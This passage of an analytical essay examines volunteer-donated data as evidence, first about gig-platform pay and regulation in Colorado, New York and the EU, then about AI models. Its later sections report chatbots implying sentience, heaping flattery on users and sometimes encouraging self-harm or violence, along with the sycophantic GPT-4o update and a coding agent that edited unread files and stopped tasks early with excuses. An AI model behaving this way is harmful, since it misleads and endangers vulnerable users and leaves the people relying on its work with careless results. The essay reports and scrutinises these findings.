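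The city then subpoenaed records from the four apps that made 99% of its app-based restaurant deliveries. The results are in the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *A Minimum Pay Rate for App-Based Restaurant Delivery Workers in NYC* (2022), which covers an estimated 122,104 couriers who worked in the last quarter of 2021. All the figures below are after expenses:

| Average per courier | Workers' survey | City's study |
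|---|---|---|
| Hourly earnings with tips | $12.21 | $11.12 |
| Hourly pay without tips | $7.87 | $4.03 |
| Monthly earnings with tips | $2,345 | About $1,000 |

Hourly earnings with tips differ by only 10%, and by 2% when the survey is compared with the city's figure for e-bike couriers, $11.99. Monthly earnings differ by a factor of more than two, almost entirely because of working hours. Couriers in the city's data averaged 20.7 hours a week, or about 90 a month, while the survey's monthly and hourly earnings imply 192 hours a month.

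Recruiting in the street probably explains much of this gap. An organiser who visits on a random day is three times as likely to meet someone who works six days a week as someone who works two. Of the couriers surveyed, 64% worked six or seven days a week. In the company data, 39% of couriers' phone numbers had deliveries recorded in two weeks or fewer of the quarter. The sample may have represented the couriers at work at a given moment quite well, but not everyone who delivered for the apps.

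This bias distorts the estimate of hourly earnings less. The city divided all couriers' earnings by all their hours, so its average also gave more weight to people who worked long hours.

The close match on hourly earnings may still be partly luck. Figueroa and colleagues say they assumed 160 hours of work a month, but $2,345 divided by 160 is $14.66, which is 32% above the city's figure. The match also depends on two larger differences that mostly cancel out. The survey's figures imply tips of $4.34 an hour, compared with the city's $7.09, but pay without tips was $3.84 higher in the survey. Falling pay between the two periods may explain some of the difference in pay without tips, since the city's data show that the apps were paying less per delivery as 2021 went on.

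The city's study also relied partly on volunteers. The apps' records contained couriers' pay and hours but not their expenses, so the city sent a survey to nearly all the couriers, and 6.5% gave usable answers. The city used these answers and market prices to estimate expenses at $3.06 an hour.

### Correcting for who takes part

Auditors most often compare their volunteers' demographics with official statistics. Men made up 96% of the Oxford sample and 97% of London's private hire drivers. This match is reassuring only if gender is related to the outcome. Whether a driver has a grievance against Uber probably matters more, but no official statistics record how many do.

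Weighting makes answers from underrepresented groups count for more and those from overrepresented groups count for less. If couriers with the longest hours are 40% of respondents but 25% of the workforce, each of their answers is multiplied by 25 ÷ 40, or 0.625. New York sorted its survey respondents into 20 groups by the apps they worked for and how many hours they worked, then weighted each group to match the full records. It could do this because it also had the hours of everyone who hadn't replied, which a union or researcher usually doesn't have.

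Weights can correct only for the characteristics that define the groups. If couriers with high costs were more likely to reply than others with the same apps and hours, the city's estimate of expenses would still be too high. Keusch and colleagues suggest that data donation studies may need to weight by people's comfort with technology as well as their age and education.

Another method is to model the decision to take part. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) surveyed people who used chatbots for companionship and asked them to donate their chat logs. The 237 donors had generally used the chatbots for longer and disclosed more to them, while people with higher well-being were less likely to donate. The researchers used a Heckman selection model, which estimates each person's chance of donating from their survey answers, then uses that estimate to adjust the analysis of the logs. The adjustment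 depends on assumptions about people's unmeasured reasons for donating, and the donated logs can't confirm those assumptions.

Publishing data and code, as the Oxford team did, lets other people find mistakes and try different definitions of pay or working time. Uber found errors in Consumer Reports' data this way. But checking the published files can't show what happened to drivers who never joined.

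Only records covering everyone can settle how far volunteered data can be generalised. Jalopnik asked Uber and Lyft for anonymised fares that outsiders could check, but neither company agreed. Colorado may eventually provide a benchmark for FairFare's results. The Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado 2024 SB075 Amended* (2024) would require ride-hailing companies to report completed trips to the state's labour division twice a year from August 2026. The signed act kept a requirement to disclose data to the division.

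## What the findings changed in laws, regulation and courts

Colorado's reporting requirement comes from Senate Bill 24-075, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 5 June 2024. The law also makes Uber and Lyft show drivers and passengers how much of each fare the driver gets. The drivers' union behind FairFare campaigned for it, and both the union and the researchers believe their data helped. This is hard to check because a law has many causes, and people who spent a year collecting evidence may be inclined to believe it mattered.

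The best evidence that an audit had influence is a document that cites it. A letter from Democrats on the House Oversight Committee, for example, drew on the Instacart price tests. Participants' accounts are weaker evidence, because participants know what happened in the negotiations but may overrate their own contribution. The mere fact that a law followed an audit is weaker still. The group Rideshare Drivers United studied 12,000 rides by 55 California drivers and put their earnings at $6.20 an hour after expenses. Calacci and colleagues write that this study helped bring about driver protection laws in other states, but they don't name the laws or anyone who relied on the study in passing them.

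### The failed bill of 2023

An earlier Colorado bill, Senate Bill 23-98, would have required ride-hailing and delivery companies to show customers and drivers how much of each payment the company kept, before the customer could tip, according to News From The States' *Colorado bill aims to increase transparency for Uber, Lyft driver pay*. The bill died in the Senate Finance Committee.

Some of the union's organisers thought they had gone into the negotiations underprepared. The companies' lobbyists could cite internal data, so legislators seemed to treat them as the experts. When the researchers proposed in June 2023 that drivers pool their records, these organisers saw a way to bring their own figures to the next negotiations.

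An early start and a sponsor who had switched sides could have got the 2024 bill through even without new data. Senator Kevin Priola, who had voted against the 2023 bill, became a sponsor of the 2024 one. Westword's *New Gig Driver Transparency Package Aims to Avoid 2023’s Legislative Roadblock* reports that Priola began talking to the bill's other sponsors in July 2023, and that they met both drivers and companies over the following months. The sponsors also put ride-hailing and delivery into separate bills.

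The researchers' data reached the public debate, though not always accurately. Samantha Dalal presented figures from more than 13,000 trips at a rally on 20 February 2024, the day of the bill's first hearing. Westword reported that, according to this data, drivers received only about 14% of what customers paid. That can't be right for a typical ride, because drivers' base pay came to about 55% of the average price in the Colorado data that the team later published. Perhaps somebody confused two figures. The 14% figure also appeared in the article's subheading while the Senate was considering the bill.

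### What the law requires

Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-075* (2024), as first introduced, defined the take rate and required companies to display it. The bill changed a lot between February and June, and the signed version doesn't contain the term.

| | As introduced | As signed |
|---|---|---|
| Shown to the driver with the offer | Estimated passenger price and driver's pay | Driver's pay, with the distance, direction and estimated time |
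| Shown to the driver after the ride | Price, pay, tip and take rate | Price, pay and tip |
| Shown to the passenger | Price, pay, tip and take rate | Price and pay, before the option to tip |
| Time to accept an offer | At least 60 seconds | No minimum |
| Rides reported to the state | All | One in 1,000, or fewer if the state allows |

The first version defined the company's share as everything it kept, including money for taxes, fees and other costs it had to pay. That would have settled the dispute about insurance in the drivers' favour. If a driver got $11 of a $20 fare, the screen would have shown a take rate of 45%, however much Uber paid its insurer. The signed law leaves the dispute unsettled, because it only requires the company to show the fare and the driver's pay.

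Calacci and colleagues say the final text came out of negotiations in which the companies also had influence. They argue that it still in effect reveals the take rate, since anyone can calculate it from the two numbers.

That is true of most rides, but tolls can distort the comparison. The driver's figure leaves out reimbursements, while the passenger's figure leaves out only the tip. Suppose a passenger pays $30, including a $5 toll, and the driver gets $15 plus $5 to cover the toll. The screen would show $30 and $15, which suggests that the company kept half, but it kept $10, or 40% of the fare without the toll.

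Under the law, drivers also get a monthly summary of their pay, miles and time. The summary lists waiting separately from driving to pickups and carrying passengers, so drivers can calculate their hourly pay with or without waiting time.

Companies must also explain a deactivation within 24 hours in most cases, and drivers have 30 days to challenge it. An independent organisation, which the state certifies and the companies pay for, can represent the drivers.

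### How much of this came from FairFare

The researchers interviewed two of the union's officials for the paper in summer 2024. The officials said the research "gave us a clearer picture of what to debate" and helped them demand transparency. The researchers point out that the union planned to keep working with them, so its officials had a reason to speak well of the research. One member of the research team was also a part-time organiser for the union.

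The researchers say they cannot trace any specific phrase in the law to their data. *Building on Colorado's Success*, a blog post about the law from CITP at Princeton, their university, goes further and says that the team and its partners "influenced negotiations and actual bill language". The interviews give some support to the claim about negotiations.

The law's main idea was already in the 2023 bill, so it can't have come from FairFare. The Colorado Fiscal Institute says in its *Comments on Proposed Delivery Network Company and Transportation Network Company Acts* (2024) that it also provided research in support of the law. The most plausible effect of the drivers' data is that organisers went into the negotiations better informed and with real examples to use.

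The most useful examples were extreme rides, such as those on which Uber kept 80% or more. The average was well below what drivers had guessed, and it hid the rides that made people angry. Citing only the worst cases would be misleading in an argument about how much Uber usually keeps. It is fairer in an argument for disclosure, because even a few such rides show that a driver can't tell from the average how much Uber kept on a particular trip.

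Influence is easier to trace in the rules a state agency writes after a law passes, because the agency publishes the suggestions it receives. Dalal suggested that companies host a database that the state's labour division could query directly. The division's later guidance describes twice-yearly reports but no such database, so the division seems not to have adopted the idea.

### Uber's lawsuit

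Uber had taken part in the negotiations, but it sued three weeks before the disclosure rules took effect on 1 February 2025, according to Colorado Politics' *Federal judge rejects Uber’s challenge, lets rideshare disclosure law take effect* (2025). It argued that the law violated the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. US courts generally let a government require a business to disclose factual information about its own service if the information is uncontroversial and the requirement serves a real public interest without imposing an undue burden.

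Uber argued that the law failed this test. Mila Rostain, a Harvard law student who writes for the labour blog OnLabor, sets out its reasons. Uber said that information about single fares would mislead passengers, who might mistake an unusually high fee for the norm. It also complained that the law requires the price and the driver's pay to appear in the largest font on the screen, so it could mention costs such as insurance only in smaller print. And it called drivers' pay controversial because drivers argue about it.

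The complaint about print size is Uber's best point, because a passenger who sees $20 and $11 in large type may well assume that Uber kept $9. The complaint about unusual fees is weaker, because passengers would also see the rides on which Uber kept very little, and they have an interest in the ride they paid for, whatever the average.

Judge Daniel Domenico refused to block the law on 31 January. Uber had weakened its case by waiting so long, according to Law360's *Uber Technologies, Inc. v. Moss et al* (2025). The judge did not make a final ruling on whether the law was constitutional, but he suggested that its rules on the timing of disclosures and on playing down other information might be too burdensome.

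Uber dropped the case in November 2025 after reaching an agreement with the state, and neither side disclosed the terms (Bloomberg Law's *Uber Settles Challenge to Colorado Driver Pay Disclosure Law* (2025)). No court settled the question, so another state that copies the law could face a similar lawsuit.

Three days after Uber's filing, the state updated its guidance, the Colorado Division of Labor Standards and Statistics' *Interpretive Notice & Formal Opinion (“INFO”) #23B* (2025). Under this guidance, companies may let passengers tip during or before a ride, because they can show the expected price and driver pay in advance. Uber had stopped letting passengers tip during rides when the law took effect, and had blamed the law. The guidance may reflect the settlement, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

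Uber also withdrew a benefit that let drivers who accepted most offers choose the areas where they worked. Many drivers saw this as retaliation. The law forbids companies from restricting a driver's area preferences because the driver turned down rides, so Uber probably couldn't keep the benefit as it was, but it could have extended the benefit to every driver.

### The 2026 attempt to cap the companies' share

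Once passengers and drivers could see how ride-hailing companies split fares with drivers, some legislators tried to regulate the split. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1273* (2026) would have banned the companies from keeping more than 20% of any fare.

The bill opened with a list of findings about the industry, in which its drafters cited "anecdotal reports" rather than an audit. According to these reports, companies took 60% or even 70% of some fares. The drafters also wrote that the companies' share was growing, although in FairFare's Colorado data Uber's take rate fell sharply after 2022 and began to rise again only during 2024. They did not use FairFare's averages, and may not have known of them.

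In TSS Colorado's *Legislators again look to boost rideshare safety* (2026), a board member of a drivers' cooperative estimated that the cap would give Colorado drivers another $22 million a year. Uber answered that insurance and other costs required by the state already took more than 20% of each fare, and that the cap would force it to double its prices.

The doubling of fares is calculated correctly, but it rests on the questionable assumption that the company would keep the same dollar amount per ride. If a $25 fare gives the driver $15 and the company $10, the company could keep $10 under a 20% cap only by charging $50, of which the driver would receive $40. Prices would rise less if the company accepted a smaller amount per ride, but that amount could not stay below its insurance costs for long, and the bill as introduced counted insurance as part of the company's share.

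Uber also objected that the cap applied to every ride separately. The company said it lost money on about a quarter of its Colorado rides, which it makes up for on others. Suppose it keeps −$2, $6, $8 and $8 from four $20 fares, for a total of $20, or 25%. The cap would reduce each of the three profitable amounts to $4 but leave the loss, so the company would keep $10, or 12.5%. A cap on the average over a month would avoid this problem, but a driver couldn't check it from a single screen.

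The House passed the bill by 38 votes to 26 on 11 May 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Colorado HB26-1273* (2026). A Senate committee killed it the next day. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For HB26-1273* (2026) records a vote of six to three against it, after Uber and Lyft testified on one side and the drivers' union on the other. Three of the six were Democrats, including Senator Matt Ball, who doubted that the bill would do what its sponsors expected.

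Opponents had repeatedly cited a National Bureau of Economic Research study of Seattle. According to TSS Colorado's description of the study, drivers earned less after the city raised their rates, because demand fell while more drivers joined. This can happen whenever a rule raises pay per trip without limiting the number of drivers. For example, a driver who does two trips an hour at $12 each earns $24 an hour. If the rate rises to $15 but the driver gets only three trips every two hours, hourly pay falls to $22.50.

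### Whether disclosure changes anything by itself

Sceptics of transparency laws say that a driver who can see a bad split of the fare still has to accept it. Calacci and colleagues mostly agree, calling disclosure "largely toothless" unless somebody analyses the data and enforces the rules. The law they helped with sets no minimum pay.

Rostain gives the example of a passenger in Colorado who pays $70 for a 35-mile trip and now learns that the driver gets $25. The company keeps 64%, and neither the passenger nor the driver can change that on that ride. The passenger also doesn't see the nine minutes the driver spent getting to the pickup, or the cost of running the car. At the 2025 federal mileage rate of 70 cents, which covers wear and insurance as well as fuel, 35 miles would cost $24.50.

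Rostain still thinks disclosure is worthwhile. Companies have often warned passengers that better pay for drivers would mean higher fares, and passengers who know how little of the fare reaches the driver may be less willing to side with the company. They might also tip more. Uber predicted the opposite but gave no data, and some drivers reported higher tips. Uber had removed the option to tip during rides, so a fall in tips would not show that passengers had reacted badly to the figures.

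There appears to be no published comparison of Colorado drivers' pay before and after February 2025. Such a comparison alone would be weak evidence of the law's effect, because drivers' gross pay per trip rose 7.6% across the US in the year to mid-2026, according to the Gridwise figures. Pay in Colorado would have to rise faster than in similar states to suggest that the law had helped.

The state's own data will help only partly. Companies had to send their first reports, covering January to June, by 1 August 2026. They must report the passenger's price and the driver's pay for each sampled ride, as well as total pay, hours on jobs and miles for every driver who logged in. Since the state designs the sample, drivers' willingness to take part can't bias it. If a company has five million rides in half a year, a sample of 5,000 would give its average take rate to within about half a percentage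 point, assuming the rate varies by about 20 points from ride to ride. The reports are public records, though the companies may object before the state releases them.

The reports start 11 months after drivers and passengers began to see the figures, so they contain no baseline. The records that drivers had linked to FairFare go back to 2017 and could supply one, although the drivers who volunteered them may not be representative.

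Enforcement relies on complaints. A company that breaks the law may have to pay $1,000 to each affected driver or passenger, plus a fine of $100 per violation, and people can also sue. Failing to show the figures to 2,000 drivers could therefore cost $2 million in damages. In practice the penalties may be much smaller. The state budgeted for one and a half extra staff. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1273* (2026), an official estimate of the fare cap's cost, forecasts little revenue from fines because state law encourages the labour division to waive most of them once a company complies.

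Drivers who fear deactivation can complain anonymously, but the Colorado Division of Labor Standards and Statistics can't award penalties to those who do, according to its *Transportation Network Company Complaint Form* (2025).

Colorado's law probably won't raise pay on its own, as sceptics say, but it makes the next audit much easier because drivers no longer need Argyle or a court to find out what a passenger paid. A union could now collect the same figures from photographs of drivers' screens.

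Washington State's House Bill 2076, a 2022 law, required disclosure and set minimum rates per mile and per minute. FairFare did not exist yet, so it could not have influenced the law. Instead, the law's rules on compensation for wrongful deactivation gave the researchers a reason to build FareShare.

Chicago and New York City publish data on individual rides, which researchers have used to look for price discrimination. City officials told the Princeton team that Chicago's system cost about $35,000 to set up and $65,000 a year to run. Those costs are too low to justify withholding the data. The published data omit some details, such as whether a driver works full-time, so they can't replace drivers' own records.

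### Instacart and the pricing laws

Instacart ended its price tests without any new law. Groundwork Collaborative's *Facing Backlash and FTC Probe, Instacart Ends Pricing Experiments* (2025) credits the group's own study, a letter from Senator Chuck Schumer to the Federal Trade Commission, and the investigation that the commission then opened. The group has an interest in claiming credit, and the order of events can't separate the effect of the study from that of the investigation. But the tests ended so soon after the study came out that it very likely played a part.

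New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act has a weaker connection to the Instacart study. It requires a notice when an algorithm sets a price using the customer's personal data. The Act took effect in November 2025, a month before the study's findings, so they can't have caused it.

The law might not have applied to what the volunteers found. Instacart says it assigned shoppers to prices at random. If so, it used no personal data to set the prices and did not have to notify anyone, even though two neighbours could have paid different prices for the same eggs. To prevent this, a law would have to require equal prices for everyone in the same store at the same time, which Instacart now promises voluntarily.

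### Dismissal by software under European law

European drivers have had more success in challenging particular decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply, for instance where a contract makes the automation necessary, but the person can then usually request human review and contest the decision. Most disputes are about whether the decision was "solely" automated, because a company can say that an employee looked at the case.

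Drivers whom Uber had dismissed for alleged fraud took it to court in Amsterdam, with the support of Worker Info Exchange. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, and in March 2021 the district court accepted this. In April 2023 the appeal court disagreed about several of the drivers, because Uber hadn't shown that its staff did more than go along with the software. On the same day it ruled in the cases against Uber and Ola about drivers' access to their data. That October the district court found that Uber had still not properly explained its automated decisions to two drivers, and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

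A complaint in France led to a much larger penalty. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group, complained to the French data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The case passed to the Dutch authority because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the Dutch authority fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly, €290 million in 2024 for sending their data outside the EU, and €824.99 million in August 2026 for automated decisions. Uber said it would appeal against the last fine.

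The 2026 decision covers temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found that no human took part in any of them.

The CNIL's announcement traces the case to the drivers' complaint, so the link is unusually well documented. But the complaint was not an audit, and its strength did not depend on how typical the 170 drivers were. They only had to persuade a regulator that there was something to investigate, and the regulator could then examine how Uber made its decisions. An audit meant to start an investigation can therefore use a far smaller and less representative sample than one meant to estimate average pay. However, the drivers waited six years, and the fines go to the Dutch state.

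Colorado's law offers less protection against the same practice. The state's guidance gives the example of a driver whose approval rating drops to 48% when the company's published minimum is 50%. The driver objects that the reviews were unfair, but the company upholds the deactivation based on the rating alone. The guidance treats this as lawful because the company followed its own policy.

The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had until 2 December 2026 to write into national law, goes further than Article 22. It requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and gives the worker a right to an explanation and a review. Platforms must also tell workers and their representatives about automated systems that support important decisions, so a company can't avoid this duty by having an employee approve what the system recommends. The directive bans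 some uses of data, including inferring a worker's emotional state.

The European Commission proposed the directive in December 2021, nine months after the first Amsterdam judgments. The drivers' cases may have encouraged the proposal, but the dates don't show that, particularly as the drivers had by then lost their claims about dismissal. The directive could still help auditors, because worker representatives would get a description of the system from the company and so know what to ask for in an access request. The Oxford researchers had to work this out from dozens of files.

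### The collective action over Uber's pay algorithm

In September 2026 a foundation connected with Worker Info Exchange extended the legal challenge from dismissal to pay. The foundation, Stichting WIE International, filed a collective action in Amsterdam under Dutch law, mainly on behalf of drivers in the UK and the Netherlands, according to MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026). It alleges that Uber sets pay and allocates work through solely automated decisions that include profiling, and that Uber unlawfully trained its algorithm on drivers' past data. Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm* reports that the claim covers about 241,000 drivers and seeks compensation and an order to stop.

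Worker Info Exchange also supplied the records for the Oxford study, so the study is an obvious source of evidence for the claim, though it would help with some parts of the case much more than others. The Irish Examiner's article doesn't mention the study.

To win on Article 22, the drivers have to show that software alone made the decisions and that the effects were significant. They don't have to prove that their pay fell. One fare that is 50p too low is hardly significant, but thousands might be. The Oxford data can show how much money was at stake, since pay for all available time fell by 14% after inflation when dynamic pricing arrived.

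Compensation is harder to win, because drivers would have to show that the unlawful conduct caused their loss. The Oxford researchers said their design couldn't isolate the effect of the pricing algorithm, and longer waits accounted for most of the fall. Uber will probably quote them on this in its defence.

The drivers' most serious allegation is that the algorithm learns the lowest pay each of them will accept. Uber denies this. It says it doesn't adjust a trip's price to an individual driver's behaviour or use a driver's history of accepting or rejecting trips to personalise offers. It also says dynamic pricing lets it pay more for unattractive trips.

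In response, the drivers can cite a 2023 remark by Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, about "targeting of different trips to different drivers" according to their preferences and behaviour. That remark is compatible with Uber's denial, because Uber could offer everyone the same pay for a given trip and still send the poorly paid trips to drivers who tend to accept them. Those drivers would earn less even though no price was personalised. The claim covers the allocation of work as well as pay, so Uber's denial addresses only part of it.

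The Oxford study does not support this theory and may count slightly against it. Drivers whose pay rose under dynamic pricing had accepted slightly more of their offers than the others. If the algorithm exploited willing drivers, the opposite should have been true. The difference was small, though, and drivers may accept more offers because they get better ones.

Uber's records should allow a direct test of whether drivers who usually accept trips are offered less. When one driver declines a trip, the app offers it to another, so the records must include many trips offered to two or more drivers. An expert could compare those offers, allowing for the seconds between them and each driver's distance from the pickup. The expert would also need to check which trips Uber sent to which drivers, because equal pay for the same trip wouldn't rule out targeting.

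## Users' own records as evidence about AI models

Uber drivers needed data protection law to get their full records, but users of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT can download their conversation history. The file contains the model's answers, so researchers don't have to work out what a column means, as the Oxford team had to with Uber's tables. It doesn't show the answers other users received, or whether the model would have answered the same question differently an hour later.

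### Conversations that fed delusions

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied the chats of 19 people who reported that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Some of these people, or their relatives, answered a public survey. The Human Line Project, a support organisation, supplied others' logs after removing identifying details. Journalists had already investigated some of the cases and confirmed the real-life events described in the chats.

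The logs held 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation had 14 messages but the mean was 82, so a small number of very long conversations made up much of the data.

The researchers, who included a psychiatrist, read through the logs and drew up 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do, such as expressing suicidal thoughts or claiming to be conscious. They then had Google's Gemini 3 Flash score from 0 to 10 how well each code fitted a message. To check the scores, they coded 560 examples by hand. Gemini agreed with the majority of the human raters 77.9% of the time, and the humans agreed with one another only slightly more. The results for one code, for chatbots that misrepresent their own abilities, mean very little because Gemini's agreement with the humans was barely better than chance.

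By this count, the chatbots implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages. They attributed great significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%, and one chatbot told a user that an idea could be worth billions.

The most serious findings are based on far fewer messages. Two researchers read every message that Gemini had flagged as suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 of the 81 suicidal ones and 82 of the 133 violent ones. Their review removed false alarms but did not look for messages Gemini had missed, so the true numbers may be higher. After suicidal messages, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%, or about seven cases. After violent messages, it encouraged the user in 33.3% of cases and discouraged them in 16.7%. Moore and colleagues also give the share encouraged as 17%, probably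 by mixing up the two figures. They also give two counts of the users who expressed romantic interest, 15 and all 19.

These chat logs can prove that chatbots have encouraged violence and self-harm, but not how often, because the researchers recruited people who had been harmed and left out logs without signs of delusion.

Users' records are also weak evidence about what causes a delusion. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, but someone who has fallen in love with a chatbot will probably both say so and keep talking. The codes for sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with people to please them) include restating what the user has just said, which chatbots also do in ordinary conversations.

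OpenAI announced changes in August 2025, before the researchers began collecting logs. It said that ChatGPT would direct people in crisis to real help, and that human reviewers would see chats suggesting that a user might physically harm someone. Most of the donated chats were with GPT-4o, but the researchers also found sycophancy and delusional content in the chats with its successor, GPT-5. They had too few GPT-5 chats to compare the two models. The researchers want companies to give independent researchers anonymised records of harmful and borderline cases, which could show how unusual these 19 people are.

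### Chat histories from a wider group

Logs from people who volunteered for reasons other than having been harmed would also help. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026), 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated their exported ChatGPT histories, which contained 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026. The researchers recruited them through Clickworker, a site that pays people for small online tasks, and about two-thirds of the participants were men.

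*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) uses the same logs to judge the advice people received when they asked about their health. The paper describes the donors as a convenience sample, so they may not be typical of ChatGPT users in the four countries. Before each upload, a script on the donor's own device removed names and email addresses, much as Port filters social media files.

For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people obtained their ChatGPT histories under the GDPR and donated them. They had to share their conversations but could withhold other files, such as uploaded pictures. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) uses this collection to examine ChatGPT's memory, a feature that stores details about a user for later conversations. Test accounts would be a poor substitute for these records because their histories are invented.

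Moore and colleagues have published their codes and software, so other researchers could use them on these larger collections to measure how often chatbots attribute great significance to ordinary users. If chatbots did so in a third of their messages, as they did with the 19, the figure for the 19 would be little evidence about delusions. It would be much more worrying if the share among ordinary users were 3%.

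Even 1,252 donors are too few to measure how common the severe cases are. If such a case affected one user in 1,000, there would be a 29% chance that the sample contained none. The people most at risk may also be less likely to donate. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, the most intensive chatbot users were less willing to share their logs. Donors could also remove sensitive passages before sharing them.

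### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Even without pooling records, users can notice that a model has changed. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter people and agree with them far too readily. Users complained, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days (The Decoder, *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone*, 2025). OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

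OpenAI confirmed that the users were right, and reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's own checks had missed the problem. The new version did well on standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small group of users who got the new version in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company later suspected that several changes had combined to cause the fault, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

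Users' reactions therefore probably helped cause the fault and then helped expose it. A compliment that is pleasant in one answer can be tiresome by the tenth, so people may rate each answer highly and still dislike the model after using it for a weekend. An audit that asked volunteers to rate single answers could easily have made the same mistake as OpenAI.

### The logs from Claude Code

Programmers who use coding agents have more detailed records than most chatbot users. Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic, reads and edits files on a user's computer and saves a log of each session there. In early 2026, many of its users complained that it had become careless. One was Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, whose complaint on the code-sharing site GitHub drew wide attention, according to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*.

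The complaint came with data. The same analysis appears under the username benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, and covers 6,852 session logs from 30 January to 1 April. Claude itself wrote it. The main finding was that the agent had stopped reading code properly before changing it:

| | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
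|---|---|---|---|
| Files read for each edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files it had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |

Another result is much weaker evidence, though it sounds more dramatic. A script that detected the agent making excuses or stopping early triggered 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March, and never before. But the user wrote the script in response to these incidents, so it may not have existed earlier. The earlier count of zero would be evidence only if someone had also run the script on the old logs.

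The analysis attributed the problem to a cut in "thinking", the reasoning that the model writes out before it acts. Claude Code began hiding this text from users in early March, but each block of thinking still carried a coded signature. Where the text was visible, longer text came with longer signatures. The signature lengths suggested that thinking had fallen from about 2,200 characters in early February to about 600.

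Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied that hiding the thinking text changed only the display. An estimate from the logs supports this, because thinking had already fallen by 67% in late February, before Claude Code hid any of it. Cherny acknowledged two other changes that would have affected thinking. From 9 February, a new model, Opus 4.6, set its own thinking length, and in early March Anthropic lowered the default "effort" setting from high to medium, though users could raise it again.

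Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentions some people's suspicion that the tool hadn't changed, and that users noticed more of its flaws only because they had grown used to something that once seemed magical.

That can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic confirmed a real decline on 23 April. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traced the complaints to three changes:

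- On 4 March it lowered the default effort, which it reversed on 7 April.
- On 26 March it tried to save time by deleting old thinking once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug deleted it again at every later turn, so the agent kept forgetting why it was doing things. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April it told the model to keep its messages short, which made its code worse. It withdrew the instruction four days later.

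Anthropic said it never intentionally degrades its models. But it made the first change deliberately, knowing from its tests that medium effort gave slightly worse results. It considered faster answers worth the slight loss in quality and announced the change in the app.

The company's account confirms the users' complaint but doesn't fully explain the logs. Reads per edit fell from 6.3 in the first week of February to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the first of the three changes. The new model's control over its own thinking fits the timing better, but Anthropic does not list it as a fault.

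The user's work may also have changed. The percentages in the analysis imply that the good period contained only about 1,200 edits, compared with 15,000 in the bad one. An agent may also need to read more when it starts on unfamiliar code. The user ran one to three sessions at once in February but ten or more in March, which could have affected the March figures but not the fall in mid-February.

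Giving the agent the same tasks every week, with the same settings, would separate changes in the agent from changes in the work, but detecting a small change would take thousands of tasks. On one of Anthropic's tests, the instruction to be brief lowered performance by 3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 70% to 67%, a tester would need about 3,800 tasks before the change and another 3,800 after it. A programmer who feels that an agent has become slightly worse this week may be right, but a few days' work isn't enough to confirm it.

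Anthropic's staff and automated tests did not reproduce the faults at first, partly because employees were using a different version of the software. The company thanked the users who had posted specific examples that its engineers could reproduce. Some users were still angry that the company had taken so long to admit the problem, and Fortune (2026) reported that they felt "gaslit".

### Codex, where OpenAI found no general decline

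Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had similar suspicions in autumn 2025. Complaints grew around the launch of a new model on 15 September. In a discussion on OpenAI's forum titled *Codex is rapidly degrading*, people described Codex as almost unusable for even the smallest tasks.

OpenAI assigned a team to investigate, had all its staff use the same version as customers, and linked users' reports to the exact hardware that had handled each request. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), published on 31 October, reported that the team had found several small faults but no large one that would explain a steady decline. Some older machines gave slightly worse results, and a bug that made the agent switch languages in mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. In a growing share of sessions, Codex had also run out of room for the conversation and continued from a summary of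 it, and its performance fell with each summary. Some people may therefore have had worse results even though the model was the same.

The investigation missed at least one fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch traced a bug to a release of 1 October and reported it on 8 January 2026, with instructions for reproducing it. OpenAI merged a fix the next day. A security feature had changed the settings that Codex passed to other programs, some of which then switched to slower methods without warning. Fitch found that this happened only on computers set up in certain ways, which may be why OpenAI's tests didn't catch it.

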